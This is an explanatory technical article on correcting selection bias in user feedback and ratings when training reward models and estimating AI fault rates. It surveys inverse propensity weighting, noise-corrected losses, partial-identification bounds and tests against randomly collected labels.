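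Finally, Wang and colleagues used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small language models, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge their answers to harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers on the HarmBench test was 83.8% with the naive reward model, 90.6% with the best rival method and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. On the WildGuardMix test, the shares were 76.5%, 84.1% and 88.3%. For Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM raised the HarmBench score from 90.8% to 98.2%. The judge counted refusals as safe, so these tests don't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests.

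The safety results also depend on simulated users who like safe answers. One HarmBench prompt asks how to get malicious software past an antivirus program. A real user who asks this is more likely to copy instructions than a refusal, so training on what real users copy could make a model less safe, even if the method estimated perfectly what they like.

### Correcting wrong labels at the same time

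*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses learning from clicks, copies and upvotes, which are sometimes wrong and which users give mainly on answers they feel strongly about. Its loss function corrects for mistaken feedback and uses inverse propensity weights to account for the selection. Wang, Pan and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench after training language models with the resulting reward model.

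Three of the researchers had already worked out a combination of this kind for recommendation systems, in Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*. Let u be the chance that a user gives a thumbs-down to something they like, and v the chance that a user gives a thumbs-up to something they dislike. For a thumbs-up, the corrected loss is

[(1 − v) × loss if liked − u × loss if disliked] / (1 − u − v).

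The formula for a thumbs-down swaps u with v and "liked" with "disliked". If users give a thumbs-down to 20% of the items they like (u) and a thumbs-up to 10% of the items they dislike (v), a thumbs-up counts as 1.29 × (loss if liked) − 0.29 × (loss if disliked), and a thumbs-down counts as 1.14 × (loss if disliked) − 0.14 × (loss if liked). Because liked items get 80% thumbs-up and 20% thumbs-down, the "disliked" terms cancel on average, leaving exactly the loss if liked. The method then divides by the propensity.

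Li and colleagues estimate u and v from a model's highest and lowest predictions. If users are certain to like at least one item and certain to dislike at least one other, the highest predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 1 − u and the lowest is v. This method assumes that the error rates are the same for every item, and it relies on extreme predictions, which are often unreliable. In a simulation based on film ratings, the doubly robust version of the correction reduced the error in all six scenarios, but the error was about 2 to 9 times as large with estimated u and v as with the true values. The simulation also gave the method approximations of the true response probabilities, which depended on the ratings themselves. An operator would not have these approximations.

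Weighting has a better chance of working here than when an operator records only the topic, because a reward model takes the whole answer as input. If the text alone determined whether an answer was good, selection could not depend on quality once the text was known, so the labels would be missing at random. But a reward model doesn't detect everything in a text. It may fail to distinguish two polished answers when one cites a paper that doesn't exist, while users who look up the reference will complain only about that answer. Users' opinions also depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the code ran on their computer.

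In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on both ImplicitRM and CausalRM, write that error rates that vary between answers are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". This also applies to ImplicitRM, because counting silence as dislike gives the wrong label to an answer that a user liked but didn't copy. In the 8% example, 90% of liked answers are mislabeled if users act on 10% of them, and 20% are mislabeled if users act on 80%.

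CleanRM therefore sets aside correct labels for 5% of the training data. A network estimates two error rates for each answer, and CleanRM uses them to convert the noisy labels into estimates of the true ones. It trains the network to make these estimates match the correct labels of similar answers. The reward model then learns from the noisy data using the corrected loss above, with separate error rates for each answer. On HelpSteer with simulated errors, R² was −0.19 without correction, 0.29 for the best method that had no correct labels, and 0.34 for CleanRM. CleanRM's R² fell to 0.10 when the researchers replaced the separate error rates with a single one.

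Pan and colleagues suggest targeted expert audits as one source of correct labels. Auditing a random sample of answers would be safer, because labels from suspicious answers alone would bias the reward model.

An earlier method avoids the need for correct labels by discarding those that contradict the labels of similar answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to remove errors, but with selective feedback it could also remove the most informative labels. If 95 users approve of well-written answers and 5 complain after finding invented references in similar ones, the method could discard the 5 correct complaints because they contradict the other labels. The paper's results are somewhat reassuring about the datasets used to test ImplicitRM. An automated check flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of their labels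 as possible errors, compared with 39% and 48% in two other popular datasets.

### Whose preferences the feedback reflects

Even correct feedback can mislead a reward model if it comes mostly from one kind of user. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat reward modelling as a causal problem and describe three persistent difficulties. A model may learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers, such as length. Users may want different things. And a user's characteristics may influence both the prompts in the data and the preferences, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the user.

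Suppose 30% of users are experts who prefer concise answers and 70% are beginners who prefer explanations. If experts rate six times as often, they provide 72% of the ratings, and the reward model learns to score concise answers higher for everyone. If the log identifies the experts, the developer can weight the ratings to match each group's share of users, or train the model to give different scores for different users. If experts also write nearly all the technical prompts, the log will contain hardly any data on what beginners want from a technical answer, and weighting can't supply it.

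Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational data. For example, a developer could randomly choose which version of an answer each user sees, so that the groups seeing each version are comparable. But randomization doesn't control which users react. In the example at the start of this section, assigning short and long answers at random would still give copy rates of 4.75% and 17%.

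### Follow-up messages and mouse movements

The last answer in a conversation gets no follow-up message, and this missing feedback can distort training. Suppose that after an answer that solves the user's problem, 70% of users leave, 25% ask about something new and 5% complain. After an answer that solves half the problem, 10% leave, 80% ask for the rest and 10% complain. If the developer drops answers without a follow-up and counts every follow-up except a complaint as approval, the complete answer scores 83% (25 of 30) and the incomplete one 89% (80 of 90). Training on these scores would teach a model to leave things out. Counting departures as approval would give 95% and 90%, which ranks the complete answer higher, but it would also reward answers so bad that people give up.

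A user's follow-up message may also explain what was wrong with an answer. Jin and colleagues, who counted such messages in ChatGPT conversations, have a model use them to revise the unsatisfactory answers. A language model can learn more from a revised answer than from a thumbs-down, but the revision can only correct faults that users noticed and mentioned.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studies signals that people give without deciding to respond. The researchers collected workers' preferences between answers and data on their behaviour, then trained reward models to predict the preferences. Adding the behavioural data, especially mouse movements, made the predictions much more accurate. The researchers used these predictions to train language models with a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less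 likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Their version gives more weight to preferences that the reward model predicts confidently.

This design avoids the ambiguity of copies, because the workers stated their preferences and the mouse movements only helped to predict them. A developer could learn the connection between movements and preferences from a paid panel, then apply it to users who never rate anything. This assumes that ordinary users move the mouse the same way as paid workers when they like an answer. To check, the developer could ask a random sample of users which answer they prefer and compare their replies with the predictions.

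## Bounding the bias that cannot be removed

An operator who has only the 1,400 user ratings can still draw reliable conclusions about the fault rate by stating them as a range. The usual procedure is a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the result under different assumptions about the missing labels. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) starts with no assumptions and then adds stronger ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a review of such methods, advises researchers to report how much each added assumption narrows the range.

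### Worst-case bounds

The overall fault rate combines the rates among labelled and unlabelled outputs:

fault rate = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0).

In the running example, users rated 1.4% of the outputs and reported faults in 35.7% of those, so reported faults make up 0.5% of all outputs. The other 98.6% could all be sound or all be faulty, so the fault rate lies between 0.5% and 99.1%. The width of this range equals the share of outputs without a label, so a longer log with the same response rate would not narrow it.

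The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023). Manski answers that if the bounds are wide, researchers should admit that they can't draw the conclusions they wanted. He thinks the usual alternative, assuming that labels are missing at random, is rarely credible for data collected by passive observation, which would include user ratings.

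Worst-case bounds are more useful when few labels are missing. Suppose an operator draws 1,000 outputs for a random audit, but reviewers finish only 900 and find 90 faults. The fault rate in the sample is between 9% and 19%. Knowing why labels are missing can narrow this range further. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) calculates bounds for a survey of HIV in Malawi in which some results were missing because of careless data collection unrelated to infection. Similarly, if 70 of the 100 reviews are missing because of a random storage failure, the operator can drop those 70 outputs and calculate the bounds from the other 930, which narrows the range to between 9.7% and 12.9%. The Malawi study also treats people who had moved away as missing at random, which is harder to accept because illness can be a reason to move.

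For user ratings, the operator needs assumptions about the response ratio, k. At the extremes of the worst-case range, k takes absurd values. A fault rate of 0.5% would mean that users had rated every faulty output, which would make k 111. A fault rate of 99.1% would mean that they had rated every sound output but only 1 in 198 of the faulty ones.

| Assumption | Possible fault rates |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% to 99.1% |
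| Faulty outputs are at least as likely to be rated as sound ones (k ≥ 1) | 0.5% to 35.7% |
| k is between 2 and 10 | 5.3% to 21.7% |
| k is between 4 and 6.3 | 8.1% to 12.2% |
| Ratings are representative (k = 1) | 35.7% |

Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The last row is the most precise and the furthest from the true rate of 10%. The assumption in the second row is weak but can still be false if faults are hard to see.

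A randomised prompt makes the weak assumptions more informative. In the earlier coin-toss example, the operator asked for ratings on 50,000 outputs, and users rated 2,000 faulty and 9,000 sound ones. The worst-case range for that group's fault rate is 4% to 82%, and assuming only that k is at least 1 narrows it to 4% to 18.2%. Because the coin toss chose the group, the range applies to the whole product.

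### Finding the turning point

For any assumed k, the corrected fault rate is

500 / (500 + 900 × k).

| k | Corrected fault rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 2 | 21.7% |
| 3.15 | 15% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3% |

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. The estimate falls by 14 points when k doubles from 1 to 2, but by less than 5 points when k doubles from 5 to 10.

Often the operator only needs to know whether the fault rate is acceptable. If the limit is 15%, the conclusion changes at the value of k that makes the corrected rate 15%. That threshold is the odds of a fault among the rated outputs divided by the odds at the limit, (5/9) / (15/85), or about 3.15. The product meets the standard if faulty outputs are at least 3.15 times as likely as sound ones to be rated. With 1,400 ratings, the threshold could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.5 because of sampling error. Reporting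 it lets readers who disagree about k see whether their disagreement changes the conclusion.

*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces this kind of reasoning to a 1959 study of smoking by Cornfield and colleagues. Sceptics had suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the observed association. Few people thought that likely, so the calculation strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer.

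The method also works for hidden faults. If only 5% of a product's ratings report a fault, the product appears well within the 15% limit. The turning point is then k = 0.30, so the product fails only if sound outputs are more than 3.4 times as likely as faulty ones to be rated. That would be strange for obvious faults but is quite possible for invented citations.

### Defending a range for k

The best source for a range is an earlier random audit, because the operator can estimate k by comparing the audit with the ratings from the same period. The audit described earlier gave a k of 5, with an interval from 4.0 to 6.3. Applied to this month's ratings, that interval gives a fault rate between 8.1% and 12.2%, well below the limit.

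This assumes that k has not changed since the audit. The earlier redesign of the feedback form, for example, lowered k from 5 to 1.5. An operator who still used 5 would estimate a fault rate of 3.2% when the true rate was 10%. The uncorrected figure, 14.3%, would have been closer.

Several audits show how much k varies in ordinary conditions. If three of them gave values of 4, 5 and 7, a range of 3 to 9 would be easier to defend than the interval from any single audit. The corrected fault rate would then lie between 5.8% and 15.6%. That range includes the limit, so the operator would need a new audit to determine whether the fault rate exceeds it. The operator should also carry out a new audit after any change to the form, wherever the range falls.

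### The Cisco study

For operators that have no audit, Morandi and Viswanathan at Cisco propose using general knowledge about how users respond to feedback forms. They express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of an unknown quantity are plausible before the analyst looks at the data. A prior on k acts as a soft range, making extreme values unlikely without ruling them out.

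The researchers tested the idea on UltraFeedback, the public collection of scored chatbot answers used in the simulation described at the start. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and grouped the prompts by meaning. They dropped about half of the prompts because they fitted no group, which left 10,232 answers in 18 topics. For each topic, the simulation drew a response rate for good answers between 2% and 12%, and a value of k between 1 and 10. Simulated users who responded always judged the answer correctly. They rated 16.7% of the answers, far more than the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for real products.

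The researchers compared seven estimators. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

| Estimator | Assumption about responses | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Ratings are representative | 26.2% | – |
| Weighting by topic | Ratings are representative within each topic | 37.9% | – |
| Basic hierarchical model | The same, but topics with few ratings borrow from the others | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
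| Shared response rates | Good and bad answers have different response rates, which are the same in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Three-parameter model | One quality level and two response rates for the whole product | 37.1% | 18.7% to 58.6% |
| Separate response rates, weak priors | Response rates differ by topic and could take almost any value | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Separate response rates, informative priors | Response rates differ by topic and are probably near typical values | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

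Only the last estimator came within 20 points of the true value, and only its interval contained that value. Its prior for the response rate to good answers centres on 7%, with about two-thirds of the probability between 4% and 12%. Its prior for k centres on 2.5, with two-thirds of the probability between 1.4 and 4.6. The researchers used no informative prior for quality, because such a prior would have supplied the answer.

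In 50 further runs of the simulation with new response rates, the informative model's interval always contained the true value, while the basic model's much narrower interval never did. The informative model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, and its estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs. In the main test, its interval was 34 points wide. A random audit of about 30 answers would be as precise and would need no prior.

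The simulation was also a favourable test, because its response rates closely matched the priors. Response rates for good answers averaged 7%, the centre of the prior, and the middle value of k was about 3.2, well inside the prior's likely range. Morandi and Viswanathan write that they calibrated the 7% on data representative of the simulator. The 50 repetitions drew from the same distributions, so they show that the intervals are reliable when the priors are roughly right.

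Changing the simulated users gives a harder test. The error was 4.4 points when the maximum k was 3, 7.7 points when it was 10, and 12.9 points when it was 30. When k was 1 in every topic, the informative model was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by only 2.5. The correction made the estimate worse because the prior implied a bias that didn't exist.

### Can a dashboard reveal the response ratio?

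Morandi and Viswanathan claim that operators can set these priors from the counts on any feedback dashboard, without knowing which answers were good. A dashboard shows how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down there are per answer, but each count mixes quality with willingness to respond. If q is the share of good answers,

thumbs-up per answer = q × response rate to good answers

thumbs-down / thumbs-up = k × (1 − q) / q.

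Separating the two requires a guess about q, and the researchers suggest 50%. The response rate to good answers is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and k is the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. In their example, 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, so the response rate to good answers is 10% and k is 2.

Putting these values back into the first formula gives a q of 5% / 10%, or 50%. The result would be 50% for any dashboard, because the values came from the guess. A product with 80% good answers would show the same counts if users rated 6.25% of the good answers and half of the bad ones, for a k of 8. The spread of the priors lets the full model depart from 50%, but the overall counts provide no reason for it to do so, because 50% already fits them perfectly.

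In the running example, users give a thumbs-up to 0.9% of outputs and a thumbs-down to 0.5%. The shortcut gives a k of 0.56 and a fault rate of 50%, but the true k is 5 and the true fault rate is 10%. Under a prior with the researchers' suggested spread, a k of 5 would be extremely unlikely.

The researchers argue that the guess does little harm because the true q of any commercial product would fall between 30% and 70%. With twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, that implies a k between 0.9 and 4.7. They say this range fits comfortably within the central band of their prior, but that band runs only from 1.4 to 4.6, or from 1.1 to 3.6 after they move its centre to 2. More importantly, the paper opens with a real product whose ratings were 34% positive but whose quality they put at 83% after correction. By the odds rule, that requires a k of about 9.5, while the shortcut would give 1.9.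 Because the 83% depends on the correction, it doesn't prove that k was that high, but the researchers can't both accept it and rule out a q above 70%.

They also cite industry surveys that find 1.5 to 6 times as much negative feedback as positive. Those are ratios of counts, so they have the same problem.

The paper's better advice is to move the centres of the priors to see whether the estimate changes much, and to compare the estimate with a small set of answers whose quality people have judged. When all topics share a single k, raising it from 1.4 to 4.6 increases the estimated share of good answers in the paper's main test from 33% to 62%. The result depends heavily on the prior, so an operator should set that prior from an audit.

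### The marginal sensitivity model

An analysis with one k for the whole product ignores everything else in the log. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, starts from the propensity of each output and limits how far the true chance of a label can depart from it. For outputs with features x, let π(x) be the propensity and e(x, y) the chance of a label when the fault status is also known. The model, as Zhao and colleagues define it for missing labels, assumes that

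1/Λ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] / [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] ≤ Λ

for every x and for both values of y. The operator chooses Λ (capital lambda), which is at least 1. It is the largest factor by which knowing the fault status could change the odds that an output has a label. At Λ = 1 the labels are missing at random, and as Λ grows without limit the range approaches the worst-case bounds.

In the running example, the propensity is 1.4%, while the chance of a rating is 5% for faulty outputs and 1% for sound ones. Knowing that an output is faulty multiplies the odds of a rating by 3.7, and knowing that it is sound divides them by 1.4, so Λ must be at least 3.7. This is lower than the k of 5 because Λ compares faulty outputs with the average, not with sound ones. Rosenbaum's older sensitivity model compares the two directly, again in odds, and would need a value of 5.2. *A Risk-Ratio-Based Marginal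 Sensitivity Model for Causal Effects in Observational Studies* (2023) replaces odds with probabilities, which makes the parameter easier to compare with k, though the choice makes little difference when labels are rare.

To turn a chosen Λ into a range of fault rates, Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the propensities, usually with a logistic regression.
2. For each labelled output, work out the smallest and largest weights that Λ allows. At Λ = 2, a rating in the example could have a weight between 36 and 142, compared with 71 in ordinary weighting.
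3. For the highest estimate, give the faulty outputs their largest weights and the sound ones their smallest. For the lowest estimate, do the reverse.
4. Repeat all this on many random resamples of the log. The low end of the final interval is the 2.5th percentile of the lowest estimates, and the high end is the 97.5th percentile of the highest.

At Λ = 2, step 3 gives a range of 12.4% to 68.5%. The low end is lower than it needs to be because its weights add up to about 146,000, although there are only 100,000 outputs. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) derives the tightest bounds that the model allows. In this simple case, requiring the weights to add up to 100,000 is enough to get these bounds, and the range narrows to 18.1% to 67.4%.

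Neither range contains the true 10%, because a Λ of 2 is too small. At a Λ of 3.7, the tightest range runs from 10% to 82%, which is so wide because the model allows selection in both directions. An operator who is confident that users rate faulty outputs at least as often as sound ones can rule out values above 35.7%.

Because the limit applies to every kind of output, a small group of outputs can require a large Λ. If users react strongly to faults in tax answers but rate everything else almost at random, Λ has to be large enough for the tax answers. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) addresses this problem by limiting the average departure from the propensity instead of the largest. Zhao and colleagues point out that Λ must also cover errors in a logistic regression for the propensity, so a poor regression requires a larger value.

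A more serious limitation is that the model cannot account for faults that never appear among the labelled outputs. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that the model in effect assumes the unseen outcomes are a reweighted version of the seen ones. Reweighting zero cases still gives zero, so if no labelled output has an invented citation, the model implies that no unlabelled output has one either, however large Λ is.

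### Bounding the fault rate of unlabelled outputs

An operator may find it easier to judge how faulty the unlabelled outputs could be than to judge how users decide what to rate. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, build their framework on this idea. For outputs with features x, let δ(x) be the fault rate among unlabelled outputs minus the rate among labelled ones. Then

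true fault rate = rate among labelled outputs + share unlabelled × δ(x).

In the running example, this is 35.7% + 0.986 × (9.6% − 35.7%), or 10%. The operator doesn't know the 9.6%, but can set limits on δ(x). Setting δ(x) to zero means assuming that labels are missing at random, and leaving it unrestricted gives the worst-case bounds.

One option is to assume that the unlabelled rate is between Γ₁ and Γ₂ times the labelled rate. The true multiple here is 0.27, or 1/3.7. This matches the lower limit under the marginal sensitivity model, which Rambachan and colleagues prove restricts the multiple to between 1/Λ and Λ.

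Limits can also come from a proxy, a related outcome that the operator observes for every output, such as an AI judge's verdict. The judge in the earlier example flagged 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. It therefore disagrees with 145 of the 1,400 user ratings, or 10.4%, and flags 12.2% of the unrated outputs. If it is also wrong on 10.4% of the unrated outputs, their fault rate is within 10.4 points of 12.2%. This puts the overall fault rate between 2.3% and 22.8%.

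That range is much narrower than 0.5% to 99.1%, but the assumption needs checking. The judge would be wrong about only 6.4% of the unrated outputs in this example, so the range is wider than necessary. It could be too narrow if the unrated outputs had many faults that both users and the judge overlook. The framework can also use random assignment of cases to reviewers, which gives the intersecting bounds described earlier.

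### The Australian bank study

Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and borrowers defaulted on 2.0% of these loans within five months. Nobody knows whether the other applicants would have defaulted. Some of them may have declined the bank's offer because a competitor made a better one, but the data do not record competitors' offers.

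The researchers trained a credit score on the funded loans and then asked how well it would perform on all applications. They assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features. At Γ = 1, the score's mean squared error was 0.143. At Γ = 2, it could be from 0.138 to 0.182.

They also checked whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. Among funded loans, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes, 24% higher than the 0.136 for those with above-median incomes. As Γ increases, the range of possible errors for each group widens, and the two ranges first meet at Γ = 1.69. Below that value, the score is less accurate for poorer applicants whatever the missing outcomes were. At higher values, the difference might disappear or might be larger than the 24% measured among funded loans.

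Whether 1.69 is a high threshold depends on how the bank chose its customers. If it rejected applicants for good reasons that are missing from the data, they could well have been twice as likely to default. The study leaves this judgement to people who know the business.

The conclusion also depends on the measure of accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison with AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. AUC was 0.616 for poorer applicants and 0.603 for richer ones, so by this measure the score was slightly better for the poorer group. At Γ = 1.25, the two groups' AUC ranges already overlapped almost completely.

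The squared errors are surprisingly large, since a score that predicted the 2% default rate for everyone would have an error of about 0.02. The figures are therefore more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring how well the bank's scoring works.

### Training on a range

Bounds can also change what a classifier learns. Rambachan and colleagues train a model to predict the highest default risk that the assumptions allow, which is

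risk among funded applicants × [1 + (Γ − 1) × share unfunded].

Suppose two kinds of applicant both have a 2% default rate when funded, but the bank funds 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. At Γ = 2, their highest possible risks are 2.2% and 3.8%. The model treats the second kind as riskier because the bank has less evidence about them. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the ordinary score to this model at Γ = 2 would change the decision for 10.1% of applications.

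A safety filter trained with the same caution would treat unfamiliar topics as dangerous and block more answers to users with unusual requests.

The operator also needs a rule for acting on a range. Suppose an output's chance of being faulty is between 2% and 25%, and releasing a faulty output does five times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Count the harm of blocking a sound output as 1:

| Decision | Greatest expected harm | Greatest excess over the better decision |
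|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 × 25% = 1.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.50 |
| Block | 98% = 0.98 | 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 |

Rambachan and colleagues choose the decision with the best worst case, which here means blocking the output. Manski favours minimax regret, which minimises the greatest excess in the last column and here means releasing the output. Minimax regret suits a filter that handles many ordinary requests, because it counts the harm of needless blocking. The worst-case rule may be preferable when a single released fault could be catastrophic, though the operator could also account for that by assigning the fault a greater harm.

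Using the same range of k for every answer achieves little with reward models, because it shifts all log-odds scores equally and such shifts cancel during training. To discourage polished but faulty answers, the developer has to allow more uncertainty for polished answers than for clumsy ones. One reason to do so would be an audit that found more hidden faults in the polished answers.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a more general form of caution. It trains reward models to perform well on the least favourable reweighting of the training data within a certain distance, ρ. On RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, ordinary training of the small language model Gemma 2B averaged 72.3%. Robust training averaged 72.9% at a ρ of 0.2, a difference within the margin of error, but only 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4%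 at 1.0, which is worse than guessing. Too much caution can therefore undo what a model learns from the labels, and reweighting cannot add kinds of fault that the labels never contained.

Another approach trains the language model itself against a set of plausible reward models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the lowest reward in such a set is not always the right benchmark, and uses regret instead, for a reason similar to the one in the filter example. If one reward model gives every possible answer a low score, judging answers by their worst score lets that reward model determine the choice, even though choosing a different answer would hardly help.

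## Testing a correction against randomly collected labels

Researchers test corrections for missing labels in two ways. In the first, which is much cheaper but easier to pass, they take a fully labeled dataset, hide most of the labels by a rule they wrote, and check whether the correction recovers the full result. In the second, they apply the correction to labels that people chose to give and compare the outcome with labels on randomly chosen items.

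### Hiding labels by a written rule

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, ran the first kind of test on inverse propensity weighting. They took 100,000 film ratings, filled in the missing ones with a model's predictions, and adjusted the result to a realistic mix of stars. Then they revealed about 5% of the ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were equally likely to be revealed, and the chance fell by a factor of four for each star below four, so a five-star rating was 64 times as likely to be revealed as a one-star rating.

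They used the revealed ratings to judge several artificial sets of predictions. One set gave five stars to some one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. Another gave five stars to some four-star films, and its true average error was 0.026. The unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked far more accurate, because the one-star ratings it got wrong were rarely revealed. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

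This shows that weighting works when the weights are right, as they were here because the researchers supplied the true probabilities. It can't show that real users follow the rule. Researchers usually write a rule that the method can represent, which makes the method look better than it is.

Suppose a correction divides the odds of a fault by 5 in every topic. A researcher tests it on outputs where 5% of the code and 17.5% of the advice is faulty, hiding labels by a rule that sets k to 5 in both topics. The correction recovers both rates exactly. But if real users have a k of 20 for code and 2 for advice, as in an earlier example, the same correction estimates 17.4% for code and 7.8% for advice, wrongly ranking code as the more faulty topic. ImplicitRM and the study by Morandi and Viswanathan also rely on simulated feedback, which doesn't show whether real users' labels go missing in the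 same way.

Simulations are more informative when they test a method under difficult conditions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, simulated a video service and applied weighting with the exact propensities. When overlap was weak, a few views carried most of the weight, and the error in comparing categories was 0.052. Subtracting each user's average is biased, but its error was 0.021. With five times as many views per user, the error from weighting roughly halved. So even with exact propensities, weighting can be less accurate than a cruder method if the log is too small.

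### Yahoo's randomly chosen songs

A study of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, made the second test possible. Listeners rated songs from one to five stars, and the service used the ratings to decide what to play. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first published in 2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. They also had the ratings that the same people had already chosen to give to songs in that set. The public version of the data has about 250,000 ratings of songs that users chose to rate, from 15,400 users, and 54,000 ratings of randomly drawn songs, from 5,400 of those users (Marlin and Zemel, 2009, *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*).

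High ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. By comparing the two kinds of rating for 400 participants, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a song was to receive a rating during normal use:

| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that the listener had rated it |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star song was therefore 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song. In about 1,700 cases, people rated a song they had rated before, and the two scores mostly agreed. The gap thus came from which songs people rated, not from stricter scoring on the study's website.

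Participants' own accounts of their habits were a poor guide to which songs they had rated. When asked about songs they hear, 78% said they very often rate the ones they hate, compared with 37% for the ones they feel neutral about. Yet one-star songs were among the least likely to have a rating, probably because LaunchCast seldom played songs a listener would hate. An AI operator who asked users how often they report bad answers could be misled in the same way, because the survey would not measure selection that happens before a user sees an answer.

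Only the songs were chosen at random. The people who rated them had clicked on a link to join, and the researchers kept only those with at least ten earlier ratings. Every song in the set had at least 500 existing ratings. So the data can't show how a correction performs for people who never rate anything or for obscure songs.

### Results on the random songs

Marlin and colleagues trained models on ratings of songs that listeners chose to rate, then had them predict ratings of randomly selected songs. A model that grouped listeners by taste and ignored selection was off by 1.21 stars on average. Adding the five probabilities in the table cut the error by 41%, to 0.71 stars.

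Those probabilities came from random ratings, though. When the model learned them during training instead, it still beat the ordinary model but did not come close to 0.71, even with a strong prior centred on the right values. It tended to assign two stars to nearly all the unrated songs. Most of the random songs got low ratings, so some of its remaining advantage may have been luck. *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, an earlier paper by Marlin, Roweis and Zemel, had reported recovering the selection parameters with high accuracy on synthetic data.

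In Marlin and Zemel's tests, the two models that allowed for selection predicted ratings of random songs better, while the model that ignored it predicted ratings of chosen songs better. A developer who tested on held-back ratings of chosen songs, as is usual, would have picked the wrong model. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, give an extreme case in which people only submit five-star ratings. A model that predicts five stars for everything would then get a perfect score on the held-back ratings, even if every unrated item deserved one star.

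Schnabel and colleagues repeated the test on the Yahoo songs and on a new dataset of coat ratings. They paid 290 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find the coat they most wanted in a mock online shop with 300 items. Each person then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones, which produced 6,960 ratings of chosen coats and 4,640 of random coats. The table gives the mean squared error on the ratings of random coats and songs.

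| Method | Yahoo | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no correction | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| The same model with inverse propensity weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Bayesian model that assumes ratings are missing at random | 2.166 | 1.220 |
| Bayesian model of ratings and selection together | 2.175 | 1.214 |

Weighting cut the error by almost half for the songs but only by 9% for the coats. Selection may simply have been weaker in the shop, but the weights also came from different sources. For the coats, Schnabel and colleagues estimated propensities from recorded features such as a person's age group and a coat's colour, so they assumed that ratings were missing at random. For the songs, they used 5% of the random ratings to find out how common each star value really was, and calculated

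chance of a rating for an r-star song = share of r among chosen ratings × share of all songs rated / share of r among random ratings.

An operator can do the same with an audit. In the running example, the chance of a label is 35.7% × 1.4% / 10% = 5% for a faulty output and 64.3% × 1.4% / 90% = 1% for a sound one. The inverses of these probabilities are the correct weights, 20 and 100, which the operator could not calculate from the log alone.

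The weights are useful for training a classifier on the ratings. They don't improve the estimate of the overall fault rate, because the weighted ratings reproduce the audit's own 10% by construction. For the same reason, the random labels used to set the weights can't also test them. Schnabel and colleagues set the weights with 5% of the random song ratings and tested on the other 95%. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) set aside 5% of the random ratings for songs and 20% for coats.

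Modelling selection jointly with the ratings made almost no difference on either dataset (last two rows), which is discouraging for learning without random labels.

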